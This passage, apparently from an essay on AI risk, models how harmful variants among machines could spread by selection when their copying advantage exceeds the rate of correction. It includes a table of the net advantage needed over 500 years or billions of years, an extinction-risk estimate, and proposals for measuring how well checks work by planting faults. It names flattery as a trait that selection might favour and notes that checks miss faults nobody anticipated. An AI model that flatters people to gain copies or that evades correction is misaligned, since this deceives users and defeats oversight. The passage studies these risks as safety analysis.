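Both predictions have implications for the net advantage of harmful variants, which is their advantage in copying minus the share of carriers that correction removes in each round. Suppose a harmful variant starts in one machine in a million. For it to reach half of all machines, the ratio of machines with it to machines without it has to grow a millionfold. The number of rounds this takes is about 13.8 divided by the net advantage. The table shows how large the net advantage must be for this to happen within 500 years, or within the roughly five billion years the sun has left.

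| Time per round | Net advantage needed for 500 years | Net advantage needed for five billion years |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.008% | 1 in 130 billion |
| One month | 0.23% | 1 in 4 billion |
| Two years | 5.7% | 1 in 180 million |

Ellen's time scale therefore does not require strong selection. With monthly rounds, a 0.25% advantage over correction would let one harmful variant spread within 500 years. The reader's prediction requires correction to match or exceed the advantage of every important harmful variant almost perfectly for billions of years. This is more plausible than it sounds, because a check that repairs 4% of carriers per round can hold back a variant with a 3% advantage indefinitely. Chance would also outweigh extremely small advantages, as it does in living populations.

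The table covers only the spread of a single variant. The risk of extinction also depends on how often the traits that help machines spread are harmful to people, how often such harmful variants arise, how many must accumulate before they endanger people, and whether they can spread at the same time. Ten changes that each take 500 years would take 5,000 years if each depended on the one before.

Ellen would accept a guarantee that the risk of extinction stays below some low limit for, say, 500 years. If the limit were 1% and a round took a month, there would be 6,000 rounds, and the chance of a fatal failure in each would have to stay below about one in 600,000. Nobody could establish a figure that low just by watching the machines for a few years and seeing no accidents.

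Developers could measure some of the other quantities now. Records of which models people keep, copy and build on would show how much a trait such as flattery affects the number of copies. To estimate how well correction works, developers could put known faults into test versions and count how many their checks find. This estimate would probably be too optimistic, because developers can only plant faults they have already thought of, and selection would favour faults they had not thought of.
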